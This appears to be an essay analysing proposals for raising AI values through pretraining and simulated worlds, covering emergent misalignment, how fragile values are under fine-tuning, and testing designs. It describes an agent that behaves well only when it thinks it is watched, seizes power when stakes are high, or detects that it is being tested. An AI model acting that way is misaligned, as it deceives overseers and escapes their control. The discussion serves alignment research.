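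Ordering the text could cause forgetting, as it did for the toy network that learned about dogs before cats. A model that read simple definitions of honesty only at the start could forget them while it trained on chemistry. The scaffolded text would probably have to cover honesty repeatedly, with harder cases each time.

Researchers could find out which elements matter by training seven groups of identical models: one on ordinary text, one with all five elements, and five that each lack a different element. An eighth group should learn from text that the teacher has rewritten in a neutral style, to check whether any benefit comes only from the teacher's clearer writing. All the groups would need the same later training and the same tests.

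### Whether early values would last

Aydin and colleagues cite *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, by Korbak and colleagues (2023), as an encouraging start on bringing values into pretraining. The paper is about when alignment happens, so it is more relevant to the fifth element than to the idea of a lived childhood.

Aydin and colleagues also cite evidence that values added late are easy to disturb. Qi and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can make a model less safe even when the user doesn't intend it. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model misbehave broadly, an effect they call emergent misalignment.

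Results like these show that values learned late can be fragile, but not that values learned early would be firmer. A fine-tuned model usually keeps the grammar it learned early, but the new examples are also grammatical, so they keep reinforcing it. Early values might be like the toy network's reliance on outlines, and survive unrelated later training but give way to training that opposed them. To test this, researchers would need to give the same fine-tuning to a model with early values and one with late values, and compare how much each model's values changed.

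Emergent misalignment also raises a doubt about the first-person "I". Aydin and colleagues want it to tie together all of a model's skills, knowledge and values. A simple calculation shows how such a tie could spread damage. Let the model's conduct in situation $i$ be

$$c_i = k s + t_i$$

where $s$ is a disposition that affects every situation, $t_i$ is a habit that belongs to one situation, and $k$ sets how strongly the shared disposition counts. At first, the shared disposition produces good conduct everywhere, so $ks = 1$ and every $t_i$ is zero. Somebody then trains the model to behave badly in situation 1, bringing $c_1$ down from 1 to −1. Each training step changes $s$ by $k$ times as much as it changes $t_1$, so conduct in every other situation falls by

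$$\frac{2k^2}{1 + k^2}$$

With $k = 1/3$, conduct elsewhere falls only from 1 to 0.8. With $k = 1$ it falls to 0, and with $k = 3$ it falls to −0.8. One bad lesson therefore spreads further in a more unified character. One good lesson would also spread further, so the last few lessons matter more when the character is unified, whether they are good or bad.

Aydin and colleagues expect the tie between the model's values and its skills and knowledge to protect it, because the skills and knowledge would be hard to use against the values. The calculation leaves skills out. If corrupting a raised model also ruined its skill at chemistry, anyone who wanted to use it for dangerous chemistry would gain little. A fair test would therefore measure the model's abilities as well as its conduct after the harmful fine-tuning.

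### Good conduct in a staged world

Even if its upbringing seems to have worked, a machine that behaves well while its makers watch may be doing so because it expects them to be watching.

Consider a selfish agent that thinks it is under observation with probability $q$. Misbehaving gains it $G$ if nobody is watching and costs it $P$ if somebody is. It will behave well when

$$q > \frac{G}{G + P}$$

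Suppose stealing bread is worth 1 to an agent and getting caught carries a penalty of 9. The agent will refrain whenever it thinks the chance of getting caught is above 10 per cent. If it could seize control of the world instead, and that was worth 90, the threshold would be about 91 per cent. An agent that put the chance at 50 per cent would never steal bread, but it would seize the world. Testers could not distinguish it from an honest agent even if they ran thousands of tests with bread.

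In one test in Cannell's simulated societies, an agent eventually gains overwhelming power, with magic standing in for advanced technology. It can then give up its own life to bring back and empower all the others, or keep its power at their expense. Cannell also suggests copying the other agents out of the simulation and asking which winner's world they would choose to live in.

To keep the agents from suspecting a test, he would raise them in worlds without computers or the idea of a simulation. Panels of human judges would score their conduct, but the scores would never reach the agents, so the agents could not learn to please the judges. The judges could also inspect the agents' thoughts.

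Religion is a less obvious problem, because an agent that believes in a reward after death has a selfish reason to behave well even when it is alone. Cannell would therefore give his worlds belief systems with no divine judgement, or with judgement by arbitrary rules unrelated to kindness. He admits that belief in judgement after death has arisen repeatedly in human history, but he takes Confucianism as a hopeful exception.

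These precautions make the staged world less like the real one. An agent could be kind in a village of wizards because kindness always worked there, and behave differently among people with telephones and stock markets. Adding human players would help prepare the agent for people, but Cannell thinks too many would be risky, since players have motives of their own.

He also says he is mainly testing designs, not individual agents. After many runs inside simulations, developers would train the chosen design once more outside them, producing a new agent with a different upbringing. If upbringing strongly affects values, the wizards' good conduct is weak evidence of how this agent would behave. If the design produces kind agents in almost any world, the earlier tests are more reassuring, but their kindness comes mostly from the design.

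Raising the same design in many different worlds would help to separate these possibilities. If it produced a kind agent in each of 20 worlds not used during its development, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 300 such worlds, the limit would fall to about 1 per cent. But these figures apply only to worlds of the same general kind as those tested, and the real world is of a different kind. Researchers could partly gauge the remaining risk by making the test worlds progressively less like the development worlds and checking whether the agents behaved worse.

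A language model would be harder to keep unaware that it was being tested. Aydin and colleagues want the student model to end up with all of the teacher's knowledge, which would presumably include how people test AI. Cannell thinks an agent that had read much of the internet might recognise a simulation and spoil the test. Researchers could test the student before it read about tests and simulations, but reading about them later might change how it behaved.

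The student would also meet no one trying to trick it while growing up, because its teacher is benign and no malicious user can reach either of them. Once released, it would meet people who wanted to trick it. The teacher could write stories in which strangers try to deceive the "I", but the student would practise only on tricks the teacher had thought of.

Parents can't foresee every temptation either, but other people can also keep a grown child in check by objecting, refusing to cooperate or calling the police. Gopnik expects AI to need norms and regulations too, and compares it to electricity, which is safe in homes only because of an elaborate system of rules. Values that were good enough for a machine under such checks might not be good enough for the winner in Cannell's final test, because nobody would be left to stop it.
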